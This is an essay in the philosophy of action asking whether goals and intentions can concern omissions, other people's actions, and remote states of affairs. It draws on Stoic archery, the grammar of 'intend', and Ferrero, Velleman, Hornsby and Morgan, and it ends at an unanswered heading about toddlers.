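# Goals beyond one's own actions: omissions, other agents' conduct, and the limit on remote goals

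## What is a goal, and what is disputed about its range?

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as distinct from what merely happens to them, and the states of mind from which they act. These states include desires, goals and intentions, and each is about something, as when a person wants a holiday, aims at a promotion or intends to ring her sister. It seems that a person can want almost anything, perhaps even things she knows to be impossible. Intention looks much narrower. Many philosophers have held that a person can intend only to do things herself. On this view, a mother who says she intends her son to tidy his bedroom really means that she intends to get him to do it. Whether goals are narrow in the same way is a separate question, which is easy to overlook because everyday English uses "intention" both for what a person has settled on doing and for whatever she hopes to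 achieve by it.

### Desire, wish, goal and intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a woman who wants clean teeth and knows that she needs a dentist to get them. This desire and belief will not get her to the dentist until she intends to go. She can also want to keep every dentist out of her mouth, and having both desires is not irrational. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, makes the same point about wanting to play basketball today and wanting to finish a paper today, while knowing that one cannot do both.

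Some of what she wants lies beyond anything she could do. She may want to have brushed better as a child. A desire like that, for a state of affairs towards which she does not or cannot orient her conduct, is a wish. (Translators of Aristotle use the word more widely. His "wish" covers ends that people do work for, such as happiness, and Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, accordingly matches it with having a goal.)

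A goal is a state of affairs that an agent represents and directs her conduct towards bringing about or keeping. For example, having clean teeth becomes someone's goal when she starts to act with that end in view. She looks up the dental practices in town, tries a second when the first has no places, and stops looking once her teeth have been cleaned. Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, calls this attitude "aiming" and takes it to consist in some combination of powers. The agent as a whole is the source of her movements. She represents the goal and is guided by it, adjusts when something disturbs her progress, persists through some setbacks, and exploits favourable circumstances. She can also respond to her situation as she sees it, rather than reacting in one fixed way as a simpler creature would. An agent can aim at something without much reflection, without a plan,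 and without thinking of it as her goal, provided that she can take steps towards it and can at least notice when it has come about, so that she can stop.

An intention adds a settled commitment. Once the woman has decided to see the dentist at nine on Tuesday, she no longer weighs whether to go. She turns down a meeting at that hour and works out which bus to catch. Ferrero finds four differences between intending and merely aiming. Intentions are under rational pressure to stay stable and fit together, whereas nobody is irrational just because her aims shift or clash. Intentions let agents pursue ends much further in the future. They usually involve richer conceptual abilities, including the ability to tell others what one is doing and why. They also work as plans, because they frame later deliberation and often come with a recipe, a partial list of the steps the agent expects to take.

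### Two awards in one year

The clearest difference between goals and intentions is that a person's intentions must rationally fit together, while her goals need not. Velleman imagines an academic who applies for a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year, knowing that she cannot hold both at once. She can rationally aim at each, sending off both applications and letting the institutions decide which post, if either, she gets. But she cannot rationally plan to get the fellowship while also planning to get the professorship.

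Velleman takes the distinction from Bratman, who bases it on what plans are for. Intentions are typically parts of larger plans, which help a person coordinate her actions over time and with other people. A plan can do this only if she could carry out all of it if her beliefs were true. Bratman calls a person's intentions "strongly consistent" when she could combine them all into one plan that is consistent with her beliefs. Other things being equal, rationality requires this of intentions, but not of desires or, he argues, of the things a person tries to do.

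In Bratman's test case, a player plays two video games at once, guiding a missile towards a target with each hand. Both games are difficult, and there is a reward for hitting either target. The player knows that he cannot hit both, because the machines are linked and shut down if both missiles are about to strike. Playing both games still improves his chances of hitting something, so it is sensible to try for each target. Suppose that he hits target 1, by skill and in just the way he was trying to. Bratman holds that he hit it intentionally. But he cannot have intended to hit it, in the sense of "intend" that belongs to plans. His attitude to target 2 was exactly the same, so he would have had to intend both hits, and it is irrational to intend two things that one knows to be incompatible. Since the player is not irrational, he intended neither hit, although he was trying for each and guided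 each missile separately by its own target. In Velleman's vocabulary, each hit was a goal.

Velleman distinguishes intentions from goals by whether they settle a question. When a person forms an intention about a matter that is up to her, the intention makes the matter turn out a certain way and represents it as turning out that way. A goal does neither. The applicant's goal of winning the fellowship moves her to take measures, including planning, but leaves open whether she will win. A person can therefore pursue incompatible outcomes, even though she cannot settle questions in incompatible ways. Velleman adds that the applicant probably does not intend, in this strict sense, to get either post, since neither award is up to her, though she can intend to try.

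Velleman cites an objection to the last step from David Pears, who argued that intending to try is no different from intending to succeed, because someone who tried and failed would answer "no" if asked whether he had done what he intended. Velleman replies that the "no" answers a question about the person's goal. If asked whether he had done what he was settled on doing, the same person could say yes, because he had been in a position to settle only on an attempt. The reply is fair, but it persuades only those who already hear two senses in "intend". The behaviour of the applicant and the player is better evidence for the distinction, because both do something sensible that would be foolish if every goal were a plan.

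A restriction on intentions need not be a restriction on goals. Velleman holds, and others dispute, that one can intend only what one's intention can settle. If he is right, the restriction depends on intentions settling matters, which goals do not do. In his example, you and I each lift one end of a heavy sofa in the hope that the other will lift too. Neither of us alone has settled whether the sofa will leave the ground, so neither of us strictly intends that outcome, but it is a goal for each of us. A limit on intentions would carry over to goals only if it rested on something the two attitudes share. The reverse inference is safer, because whoever intends an end also has it as a goal, so a limit on every goal would also limit intended ends.

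### What a goal is about, and when its pursuit succeeds

Ferrero thinks that much of the confusion about the objects of intention comes from treating "What is her goal?" and "What would count as success for her?" as the same question. He distinguishes three conditions on a practical attitude such as aiming or intending.

The condition of *individuation* determines which attitude the woman has. She aims for her teeth to be clean, which makes her aim different from the aim that they be straight. The condition of *constitutive success* determines when it is correct for her to have the attitude at all, which for a goal depends partly on whether she can attain it from her current position. The condition of *executive success* determines when her pursuit has worked. The goal must come about through the proper operation of that pursuit.

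Belief requires little such care, because the same proposition individuates a belief and determines whether it is correct. The belief that it is raining is individuated by the proposition that it is raining, and it is correct if that proposition is true. With other attitudes, the truth of the proposition may not determine whether the attitude is in order. An assumption made for the sake of argument can be in order although it is false. A desire can be in order because its object is desirable, even if the object never comes about. If the object does come about, the desire is satisfied, however that happens.

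It takes more to fulfil an aim than to satisfy a desire. Suppose the woman falls off her bicycle on Monday night, and a hospital dentist who is mending her broken tooth while she is unconscious cleans the rest as well. Her goal now obtains and her desire is satisfied, but her pursuit of clean teeth achieved nothing. An aim can also go unfulfilled when the pursuit does cause the result. In an example repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, Donald Davidson described a man who shoots at his victim and misses by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man's attempt caused the death he wanted, but by such a freakish route that one hesitates to say he killed the victim intentionally. Ferrero calls such routes deviant, and they do not count as executive success.

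The goal thus individuates the aim, but an aim can be in order even if its goal never comes about, and the goal's coming about is not enough for the aim to succeed. On Ferrero's view, questions about the range of possible goals are only about individuation. He also warns that philosophers use "aim" in a second sense when they say that belief "aims at truth". They are stating a standard for beliefs in general, not saying that each believer has truth as her target in the way that the woman has clean teeth as hers.

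### The own-action condition

The dispute centres on the own-action condition, the claim that one can intend only one's own actions. Ordinary grammar seems to favour it, since people usually say that they intend *to do* something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes that people do sometimes say "I intend that" something be the case, but that one can recast this as an intention to bring it about.

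Ferrero lists the condition's defenders: Annette Baier, Jack Meiland, Hector-Neri Castañeda, John Searle, D. F. Gustafson, George Wilson, Michael Perloff, Velleman, Frederick Stoutland, Michael Thompson, and Richard Moran with Martin Stone. Baier, in papers from the 1970s, held that a person's intentions must be of her own making and must concern her own future actions. Ferrero names Bratman (for a 1997 paper), Raimo Tuomela and Kieran Setiya as critics, and he is a critic himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention also counts Wayne Davis (1984) among those who deny the condition.

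Velleman is among the defenders, but he defends a limit to what is up to the agent, which is not quite the same as a limit to her own actions. In the paper that Ferrero cites, Velleman sees nothing problematic in a commanding officer's forming intentions about what he and his subordinates will do together. If they will do whatever he tells them, what they do is up to him.

Several larger disputes depend on the condition. According to Ferrero, Thompson and Setiya both think that the right account of how intentions relate to actions depends on it. Matthew Boyle and Douglas Lavin use it to argue against causal theories of action, which explain an intentional action by the mental states that cause it. It also matters for shared intention, where each of two people seems to intend something that they will do together. These disputes are all about intention, and most of the people on Ferrero's list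 are there for what they wrote about intending. Extending the condition to goals makes the further claim that a state of affairs cannot orient a person's conduct unless it consists in her own acting.

### Two boundaries and five cases

Two questions follow, which I put in Ferrero's terms. The question about the lower boundary is whether goals are limited to the agent's own actions or can be states of affairs beyond them, including ones that come about because she holds back or because somebody else acts. The question about the upper boundary is how remote a state of affairs can be from anything the agent does before it is only the object of a wish and not a goal. Someone who accepts that goals can extend beyond the agent's own actions still has to answer the second question.

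Five cases, in order of how much has to happen besides the agent's own movements, give both questions something to bite on.

| State of affairs | What the agent might do about it | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Her arm is up | Raise it | Hardly anything outside her body |
| The room is warm | Light the stove, or leave a burning stove alone | The stove, the fuel, the draughts |
| Her son's bedroom is tidy, by his own work | Ask, remind, bribe | What her son decides to do |
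| She and her friends meet on Friday | Invite them, try to persuade them | Several people who may have better things to do |
| Today is sunny | Nothing that would make it likelier | The weather |

Even a case as simple as raising an arm involves both an action and a state of affairs. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. Something must be left over, because an arm can also go up when somebody else lifts it. A patient having an X-ray might want her arm raised and not care whether she or the nurse raises it, while a patient testing a mended shoulder wants to raise her arm herself.

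In the case of the warm room, a defender of the own-action condition can let the agent intend to warm the room, because an action includes many of its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action reports Davidson's view that a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar has performed one action that fits three descriptions, the last of which he did not intend. Joel Feinberg called this extension of actions to include their effects the accordion effect. By the same reasoning, warming the room is something the agent does. The defender does rule out an intention simply that the room be warm, whoever or whatever warms it.

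The bedroom example needs the words "by his own work" because a mother who only wants the room tidy can tidy it herself. Her son is then only one means of getting it tidied. If she wants *him* to have tidied it, his action is part of the goal and nothing she does can replace it. The meeting on Friday also includes other people's actions, but she has less reason to be sure of them, since her friends are free to stay away. She has no influence over whether the day is sunny, though she can pack a picnic in case it is.

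## Why have philosophers restricted aims to one's own actions?

The oldest argument for restricting aims to one's own actions comes from the Stoics, and it starts from the fact that other aims depend on other things and other people. A person can raise her arm more or less at will, but to have a warm room she also needs dry fuel, and to have her son tidy his bedroom she needs him to agree. The argument concerns ends of every kind, so if it worked it would restrict goals as well as intentions. Modern philosophers have relied more on the grammar of the verb "intend", and on the idea that an intention is about something to be done, not about how the world will be.

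### The archer and the target

In Cicero's *De Finibus* (Loeb translation, 1931), a dialogue written in 45 BC about the ultimate ends of life, the Roman statesman Cato the Younger speaks for the Stoics. He describes a man trying to hit a mark with a spear or an arrow. The man must do everything he can to aim straight, and Cato holds that doing so is the man's ultimate end. Hitting the mark is "to be selected but not sought", in the translation quoted in Burton's *The Metaphor of the Stoic Archer, Explained* (2022). Antipater of Tarsus, who led the Stoic school in the second century BC, had already defined the end of life as doing everything in one's power to obtain the things that accord with nature, such as health.

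The Stoics' denial that an archer's end is to hit the target seems odd, but it rests on their view of happiness. They held that happiness consists in attaining the ultimate end, and that a wise person is always happy and nothing can hinder her happiness. But wind can spoil a perfect shot, and disease can strike someone who takes sensible care of her body. If hitting targets or staying healthy were the ultimate end, bad luck could make a wise person unhappy. So the end must lie in her activity itself. Cicero has Cato compare wisdom with dancing. Medicine and navigation have ends outside themselves, a healthy patient and a safe arrival, whereas a dancer attains her end in the dancing. For the same reason, Cato says, a virtuous act is right from the moment it begins, whether or not it turns out well.

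This idea can appeal even to someone who rejects the Stoic view of happiness. Suppose that two archers shoot equally well, but the wind blows one arrow wide. Nothing either archer did explains why one hit and the other missed. They seem to have accomplished the same thing as archers, so we may conclude that both were really aiming only to shoot well.

Plutarch, a Platonist who wrote against the Stoics about a century and a half after Cicero, thought the account absurd. In *On Common Conceptions* he complained that it has the archer doing everything he can for the sake of doing everything he can, rather than for the sake of hitting the target. This description of the effort is incomplete. "Everything he can" has to mean everything he can do *to hit the target*, since an archer who was trying to shoot as far as possible, or to miss narrowly and frighten someone, would also be doing everything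 he could. The target distinguishes his effort from theirs, and it is why he allows for a crosswind and corrects his second shot after seeing where the first one landed. He cannot make this effort without directing his conduct towards the arrow's hitting the target, and to direct one's conduct towards a state of affairs is to have it as a goal.

Damski (2017), in *Kilka uwag na temat polemiki Plutarcha ze stoikami*, argues that Plutarch's attacks on the Stoics are hostile and show a poor understanding of their doctrines. A Stoic can answer the charge of absurdity. People who play golf for pleasure try hard to get the ball into the hole, although they see nothing valuable about balls being in holes. They value playing, and the hole gives them something to aim at. The target could likewise direct the archer's effort without making it worthwhile. Cato needs an answer like this because he also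 insists that health, wealth and the like are not completely indifferent. If they were, he says, there would be nothing to choose between, so life would fall into confusion and wisdom would have no function.

But even if this answer is right, goals can extend well beyond the agent's own actions. The golfer has the ball's being in the hole as a goal, in the ordinary sense that she plans her strokes around it and stops when it is there. The wise Stoic has her health as a goal in the same sense. The Stoics deny that health is good, and they deny that it is the end for whose sake she ultimately acts, but both denials are consistent with its being her goal in this ordinary sense.

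The case of the two archers is no obstacle either. Their equal skill shows that they deserve equal credit, but not that they were equally successful, because a person can choose a sensible goal, pursue it faultlessly and still fail to reach it. Philosophers who distinguish the goal from the standard for judging its pursuit, as Ferrero does, need not restrict the goal to what bad luck cannot affect.

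The Stoic doctrine may still be very good advice. Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoicism in the first and second centuries AD, divided the things that are up to us, such as our judgements and desires, from those that are not, such as our property and reputation. He warned his pupils against striving for office and wealth, and the warning would have been pointless if nobody could strive for them. He suggested that a man on his way to the public baths should tell himself that he wants both to bathe and to keep his will in harmony with nature. Then if other bathers splash him or steal his clothes, he can still do the second. He still aims to bathe, but his peace of mind no longer depends on it.

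Sellars, in *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*, finds similar advice in a book about Zen archery. According to the book, an archer who replaces the goal of hitting the target with an internal goal will both perfect his art and hit the target. This is advice for somebody who already has an external goal and whose desire to hit the target makes it harder to hit, so it cannot be a reason to think that external goals are impossible.

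### The grammar of "intend"

The modern restriction has a plainer source in the way people talk. Ferrero opens his paper with Baier's 1976 statement of it, that my intentions must concern "my own future actions". Ordinary reports of intention seem to support her. In "She intends to leave", the infinitive "to leave" has no subject of its own, and hearers assume that the person leaving is the person who has the intention. Other verbs for states of mind are less restricted. One can hope, fear or believe that it will rain, but "I intend that it rain" sounds like a claim to control the weather.

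A defender of the own-action condition can argue that the sentence about rain sounds odd because speakers understand that intending is a relation between a person and something she will do, not because of a quirk of English. Where English does allow a that-clause, as in "He intends that the lecture start on time", the defender interprets this as an intention to do what it takes to get the lecture started on time.

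However, the grammar is looser than this argument requires. "She intends for Mary to leave" is good English, and so is the more formal "She intends that Mary leave". "Try" is strict, since most speakers would not accept "She tried for Mary to leave". Linguists who study reports of intention, including Thomas Grano, therefore speak of a bias in "intend" towards infinitives whose unspoken subject is the intender. One explanation, which builds on Donka Farkas's work on infinitives in the 1980s, is that "intend" presents the intender as responsible for bringing about whatever the rest of the sentence describes. On this account, such infinitives are common because the intender is most obviously responsible for what she does herself. But she can also be responsible for Mary's leaving, if she is Mary's employer or the host of the party. The sentence about rain is odd because nobody is responsible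 for the rain.

Hornsby (2016), in *Intending, knowing how, infinitives*, notes a further difference between two ways of reporting an intention about someone else. If a mother "intends Johnnie to go to the local school", we are likely to assume that his going there is immediately in her power. If she "intends that Johnnie go to the local school", how she might bring it about seems more open. Johnnie is the one who goes in both cases, but the sentences differ in how directly the mother can secure it, which the own-action condition does not address.

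An infinitive does not guarantee that the intention is about an action either. Someone can naturally say "I intend to be buried in Devon", and she is the one to be buried, but other people will have to bury her, when she can no longer act. A defender of the own-action condition will reply that she intends to arrange her burial. Perhaps she does, but she did not mention any arrangements. The defender adds them because he already accepts the condition, so he cannot also use her sentence as evidence for it.

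Ferrero agrees that people nearly always report their intentions with an infinitive, but he tries to explain this without restricting aims to one's own actions. Suppose a woman wants to be at a party tonight and does not care how she gets there, even if someone carries her there asleep. Since nobody is likely to do that, she plans to drive, and if asked about her evening she may well say "I intend to drive to the party". Driving is only a step in her plan, but it is the informative step to mention, because a verb like "drive" conveys a pattern of movement, attention and handling of equipment. Most people's plans include some such action, and the person who will perform it is nearly always the speaker, so she has no reason to name herself a second time.

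Now suppose that her friend also says "I intend to drive to the party", but wants to show off a new car and would not bother to go if she had to take the bus. Driving is part of the friend's goal itself. The two women use the same words, but what would count as success for one would be a failure for the other, so a listener who inferred their goals from the grammar would get at least one of them wrong.

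Ferrero offers this only as a conjecture about why people speak as they do, without a survey of usage to support it. It does not need to be the whole explanation, though. If the infinitive would be just as common whether or not the own-action condition were true, then its frequency is not evidence for the condition. An argument from "intend" also could not settle the matter for goals, because people readily use "aim" and "goal" for things that are not actions. A teacher's goal can be for the whole class to pass, and a campaigner's aim can be clean rivers.

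### Intending something to do

Some philosophers accept that ordinary grammar can mislead but still think that the infinitive in "she intends to pay the bill" accurately reflects what is intended. In their view, what a person intends is something to do, such as *pay the bill*, and not a proposition, such as *that the bill is paid*. (A proposition is something a person can believe, and it is true or false.) Baier held an early version of this view in *Act and Intent* (1970), and Campbell calls it the Do-ables View in *Propositionalism about intention* (2018).

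Hornsby calls these things to do acts, and distinguishes them from the particular events that philosophers often call actions. Hans Meyer's climbing of Kibo, the highest peak of Kilimanjaro, was an event that happened once and involved Meyer. *Climb Kibo* is an act, which other people have done since and somebody may now be planning to do. An act can be very specific before any corresponding event happens. Someone may intend to donate £100 to Oxfam online, from her computer at work, as soon as she gets there. There is already something she intends to do, although the donation hasn't happened yet and never will if she forgets.

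An act in this sense is neither true nor false, has no tense, and does not belong to anyone in particular. Its connection with the agent comes from her intending it, because to intend an act is to be set on doing it oneself. The own-action condition would then follow from the kind of object that intentions have, rather than being a restriction imposed on an attitude that could have been wider.

Hornsby thinks philosophers came to treat intention as propositional for reasons that have little to do with intention itself. Some wanted a systematic account of how states of mind cause behaviour, which is easier to give if beliefs, desires and intentions all have the same kind of content. Others were thinking about practical reasoning. John Broome pointed out that a person who has decided to do something can say "I will do it". He argued that if her name is Chris, the object of her intention is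 the proposition that Chris will do it.

In Hornsby's counterexample, a powerful man called Aelfric intends that the chair of a certain board speak to the Regent. He has forgotten who the chair is, but finds him among the labelled photographs on his office wall. He decrees, "That man shall speak to the Regent", without noticing that the photograph is of himself. Aelfric now intends that a certain man, who is in fact Aelfric, speak to the Regent. But he does not intend to speak to the Regent, and will presumably wait for somebody else to do it. So an intention to act cannot be the same thing as an intention that a certain person act, even when that person is oneself.

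The example refutes Broome's simple version, but the same problem arises for belief. Aelfric could look at the photograph and believe that the man in it is about to lose his job, without believing that he himself is about to lose his job. So thinking of oneself *as oneself* differs from thinking of somebody who happens to be oneself. A philosopher who believes in propositional contents has to account for that difference whatever she says about intention, and she can then say that Aelfric lacks the intention *that I myself speak to the Regent*.

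Hornsby has a second objection, which would apply to that reply too. "She intends that she pay the bill" suggests that the woman will somehow see to it that she ends up paying, when she could just pay. "She intends to pay the bill" does not suggest this. Ferrero describes a case in which someone does arrange his own action in this indirect way. A man intends to exercise tomorrow but expects to be too lazy when the time comes, so he sets up a device that will manipulate him into exercising. If it works, he will have made it the case that he himself exercises, but he will have treated tomorrow's self much as he might treat another person who needed cajoling. People who say that they intend to exercise normally mean that they will keep the intention and act on it. Ferrero's answer is to mark this stronger relation to oneself within the that-clause. This is slightly artificial, and someone who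 already finds "intends to" perfectly clear may wonder what is gained by translating it.

Hornsby's last argument starts from the premise that anyone who intends something takes its fulfilment to be in her power. Nothing could be in her power unless there were things she could do, and nobody could know what it is to intend anything without knowing what it is to intend *to do* something. Hornsby concludes that "intends to" cannot be explained away in terms of "intends that". This may well be right, but it concerns which kind of intention a person has to understand first, and does not show that people can intend only their own actions. Similarly, a reader has to be able to read words to follow a novel's plot, but the plot is not about words. Hornsby herself allows that a person can intend that a lecture start on time when she cannot start it herself, provided that it is in her power for it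 to start on time.

Campbell argues that philosophers mostly accept the propositional view by default, without giving much of a case for it. She appeals to a metaphysical constraint on any account of intention, meaning a requirement that comes from what intentions are rather than from how people report them. Given this constraint, she argues, the Do-ables View should be the default, and nobody has yet met the burden of showing that intentions are propositional. Defenders of the propositional view can reply that shared contents help explain how beliefs and desires lead to intentions. For example, a woman believes that the room is not warm, wants it to be warm, and comes to intend that it be warm. It is easy to see how her belief and desire led to her intention if all three concern the room's being warm. This is a real advantage but not a proof, since a defender of the Do-ables View can say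 that the woman reasoned from the cold room to something she could do about it.

The Do-ables View also has to account for intentions that seem not to be about the agent's own actions, such as an organiser's intention that a lecture start on time. If the content of every intention is something to do, this must be an intention to do something like *see to it that the lecture starts on time*, which is certainly something one can do. But "see to it that" can be followed by any state of affairs the agent is able to secure, such as a room's being warm or her son's having tidied his bedroom himself. The view therefore restricts the form of intentions but leaves the range of things an agent can intend almost as wide as before. The organiser still has to keep the lecture's starting on time in mind when she checks the projector and rings the speaker's hotel.

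## What is the argument that goals reach further?

Ferrero argues against the own-action condition from how goals guide conduct. He argues that a state of affairs can guide an agent without being one of her actions, as the lecture's starting on time guides the organiser. He then argues that intentions have the same range as simpler aims, although they are more demanding in other ways.

### What makes a state of affairs a goal

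According to Ferrero, aiming is the combined exercise of five powers, and a mother who wants her son to tidy his bedroom himself can exercise them all. She is the source of her own movements when she goes upstairs to ask him, but would not be if she tripped and fell against his door. She has an idea of what she wants, so she knows what to ask for and can tell when he has finished. When he says "later", she persists and tries a different approach. She takes advantage of circumstances. If a friend of his is coming to stay, she mentions that the friend will need space to sleep on the floor, and if she finds her son already picking up his clothes, she leaves him to it. She can also act or refrain as she sees fit, so she can hold back a third reminder if she thinks it would only annoy him.

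Ferrero's test for a goal is whether it can suitably orient the exercise of these powers. The mother's goal, for her son to have tidied his room, passes this test. If her goal had been only to ask him, she would have finished as soon as she had spoken, with no reason to remind him, mention the friend or look into the room an hour later. Her actions after asking make sense only if her goal is something that he does.

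By the same test, a goal can be a state of affairs that comes about partly because the agent refrains from acting. A gardener who wants a meadow full of wild flowers leaves it unmown until August and persuades the farmer next door not to spray. She guides her conduct by the flowers, even though they depend on her not mowing, his not spraying, and the weather. Ferrero therefore counts the results of omissions, other agents' actions, and the effects of those actions as possible goals, provided that the agent can think of them. He allows that a state of affairs could be too remote to be a goal, but such a limit gives no reason to restrict goals to the agent's own actions.

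Since the mother's goal clearly passes the test, a defender of the own-action condition has to reject the test. Ferrero considers a rival test, on which the object of an aim is whatever the agent is thinking about while she pursues it. She is usually thinking about the next step, which is usually something for her to do. But people's attention varies too much for this test to work. A driver on her way to a party may think about the traffic for ten minutes and then about the party, without changing her goal. Even while she is thinking about the traffic, the party explains why she takes one exit and not another.

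The defender could also stipulate that an agent's goal must be something the agent does, and say that the son's tidying guides his mother without being her goal. He would then need another word for what she keeps checking on, and all the questions about the range of goals would arise again for that word.

### Why planning does not narrow the range

Intentions differ from aims in their stability and consistency, their reach into the future, the concepts they usually involve, and their role in plans. Ferrero finds nothing in these differences that would limit intentions to one's own actions.

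The demand for stability and consistency concerns how a person manages her intentions, whatever they are about. If the organiser intends the lecture to start at six, she should not also intend the caretaker to lock the hall at half past five. Neither event is her action, but the intentions clash just as badly as if both were. The longer reach of intentions, if anything, widens the range of possible goals to include more distant ones. And although people who form intentions can usually describe their own agency, that does not make their agency the goal.

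Plans are a harder case, because a plan does change what a person intends. Someone who intends to take the train to the airport will organise her morning differently from someone who intends to take a taxi. Ferrero therefore includes the recipe, the list of expected steps, in the content of the intention. But the steps need not all be the agent's own. The organiser's recipe may include the taxi collecting the speaker at five and the audience sitting down by ten to six. She can also usually drop a step without failing. If the taxi breaks down and the speaker walks, the lecture can still start on time through her efforts, because she rang to say which door was open.

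Ferrero concludes that the basic form of an intention is "S intends that *g*", where *g* is a state of affairs. This last step is less secure than the argument about goals, since it depends on his having listed every difference that matters. Velleman would add that intentions settle questions, and would use that to restrict what someone can intend. But even if Velleman is right, the mother and the gardener still have the goals they seem to have.

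### Where a pursuit starts and what it is about

If goals range so widely, the appeal of the own-action condition needs another explanation. Ferrero finds one in the difference between a pursuit's content and its execution. The execution always starts from the agent, because only she can directly exercise her own powers, and she has to do so from where she is, with the skills and opportunities she has there. But the goal, which gives the pursuit its content, need not be about her, just as a book need not be about its author.

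Ferrero (2022), in *Agency and time*, draws a similar contrast for actions that take a long time. A plan can be directly about the future, but nobody can act directly at a distance in time. A woman who plans in March to have a garden full of beans in July can only dig and sow in March. She has to rely on the effects of that work and on what she will do in the months between. It would be a mistake to infer that her plan is really about March, and it seems just as mistaken to infer that a mother's goal is really about her own body's movements because she can move only her own body.

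The distinction between a goal and its pursuit also explains why the agent always contributes something when a pursuit succeeds, even if she only kept watch and was ready to step in. Defenders of the own-action condition are right that her agency is always involved, but Ferrero objects that they treat it as part of the goal when it is part of the pursuit.

### Three ways of putting the agent back into the content

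John Searle and Gilbert Harman hold that an intention is partly about itself. Their view would explain why the hospital dentist's work does not carry out the woman's intention to have clean teeth. On their view, she intended that her teeth be clean *as a result of this very intention*. Since the intention is hers, she is part of its content after all.

Ferrero answers that the self-reference in the Searle and Harman view does not support the own-action condition. On that view, a mother can intend that this very intention lead her son to tidy his room. The content now mentions her intention, but what the intention should lead to is still her son's action. Ferrero also doubts that intentions are self-referential. Every intention has to work properly to succeed, so there is no need to repeat this in the content of each one. The view also implies that nobody can intend anything unless she can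 think about her own intentions, which Ferrero considers psychologically unrealistic. Some people do worry about whether their intentions work. A pianist who keeps abandoning her practice may resolve to stick to her resolutions, but that is a second goal, and her first is still to learn the sonata.

Matthew Babb makes a different argument, that every intention is about the person who has it, thought of as "I". Morgan (2018) sets out Babb's reasoning and replies to it in *Impersonal Intentions*. Babb considers the sentence "Jill intends Jack to go running". He thinks that if we took it at face value, Jill would have direct authority over Jack's agency. She would be making his decisions rather than just influencing them, and to do that she would have to be Jack. So he concludes that the sentence must mean that Jill intends that she see to it that Jack goes running.

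Morgan agrees that nobody can make another person's decisions in this sense, but he doubts that this matters here. "Jill intends that the tea be in the cup" raises the same question about what Jill intends, and it involves no decisions except hers. Babb's point about authority therefore cannot show that this sentence needs a hidden "she see to it that". The point also seems to fail in Jack's case, since Jill can guide her conduct by whether he goes running while leaving the decision to him.

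Morgan then describes how an intention could be entirely about the world. Jill intends that Ayers Rock cease to exist, and she presses a button that launches a missile at it. She never forms an intention to press the button. Some process below her conscious planning selects that movement, much as such processes select the muscles people use to raise their arms. Morgan doubts that many real cases are like this, because people who press buttons can normally say that they are pressing them. But the case only has to be coherent, not realistic, to answer Babb, and it does not require Jill to make anyone else's decisions.

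Babb also argues from the way people resolve conflicts between their intentions. On Monday, Jill decides to phone her mother at four on Thursday. On Wednesday, having forgotten this, she agrees to meet her boss at the same time. When she notices the clash, she has to decide which intention to give up, and Babb thinks that this requires her to be involved as herself. Morgan replies that even if Jill needs first-person thoughts to sort out her intentions, the intentions need not be first-personal. Someone might notice that she believes both that climate change is real and that it is not. She has noticed something about herself, but the two beliefs are about the climate.

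Morgan concedes that he has no clear counterexample to Babb. For any intention that seems to be only about Ayers Rock, one can find a matching intention to see to it that Ayers Rock ceases to exist, and claim that the two are the same. But always being able to find a match does not show that the claim is true. A less controversial claim is that people need first-person thoughts to carry out their intentions, whatever their goals are about. Morgan mentions a shopper who intends that the person making a mess in the shop stop, but who carries on making the mess because he does not realise that he is that person. He needs the thought "it's me" to know what to do. A mother likewise needs to know that it is she who should go upstairs and talk to her son.

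The defender's last attempt concedes nearly everything to Ferrero. If an aim can succeed only through the agent's own efforts, then whenever it succeeds, she has succeeded in doing something, and the defender can claim that this doing was her aim all along. Ferrero accepts that in a sense it was, but he calls it a purely formal target. "My succeeding in what I am doing" fits every pursuit equally well, so it cannot distinguish the woman whose aim is clean teeth from the woman whose aim is to meet her friends, and neither of them could use it to decide what to do next. If the defender makes it more specific, as in "my succeeding in getting my son to tidy his room", then the son's tidying is what makes it specific. The mother may care that *she* gets him to do it, or she may be just as content if he does it unprompted. Mothers differ about that, so the nature of aiming cannot settle it.

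### Three ways of getting to a party

Ferrero distinguishes three degrees to which an agent's own action can figure in what she intends. His two partygoers, who drive for different reasons, illustrate two of them. To illustrate the other, he describes a woman who intends to be at the party but has no plan to drive or do anything else in particular.

| Place of her driving | What she intends | If her car won't start and a friend offers a lift |
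|---|---|---|
| Absent | That I be at the party | She accepts, and has no plan to change |
| A means | That (by way of my driving) I be at the party | She changes her plan, and can still succeed |
| Part of the goal | That I be at the party by way of my driving | She has no reason to accept, because arriving this way would be a failure |

In the top row, her goal is that *she* be at the party, which includes her but none of her actions. Her agency comes in only because she is the one who has the intention and has to act on it. The middle row adds her driving as a recipe for getting there, which is why Ferrero puts it in brackets. In the bottom row, which fits the friend with the new car, her driving is part of the goal, so she now has a reason to stop other people from getting her there in some other way.

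Another person's action can also be either a means to one's goal or part of it. She might intend to get to the party by having her brother drive, simply because he has a car. But if she wants everyone to see the two of them arrive together after a long quarrel, with him at the wheel, his driving is part of her goal. In the same way, the son's work is part of his mother's goal that he tidy his room *by his own work*.

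Ferrero even thinks that other people's actions are in one respect better candidates for separate targets than the agent's own. When the woman decides on Monday to drive to Saturday's party, she starts a single course of guidance that runs through planning, checking the petrol and driving. The drive is a late stage of something she is already doing. Her brother's driving would be a separate course, guided by his own intention, and she would be aiming at it from outside. "I intend to drive" therefore misleadingly suggests that an intention points forward to a distinct future action of one's own.

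Some goals would make no sense without the agent in them. Suppose a woman has promised to visit a friend in hospital on Sunday. As she leaves, she meets two neighbours who have each promised to visit someone in another town and have missed their train. If her goal is that promises be kept, she has a reason to drive them there instead, because two kept promises are better than one, but if her goal is that *she keep her promise*, she goes to the hospital. Somebody else could drive the neighbours and serve the first goal, but nobody else can keep her promise. Both are genuine goals. The own-action condition fits the second kind well, but it wrongly treats every goal as if it were of that kind.

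### Do toddlers want to help, or want the person to be helped?

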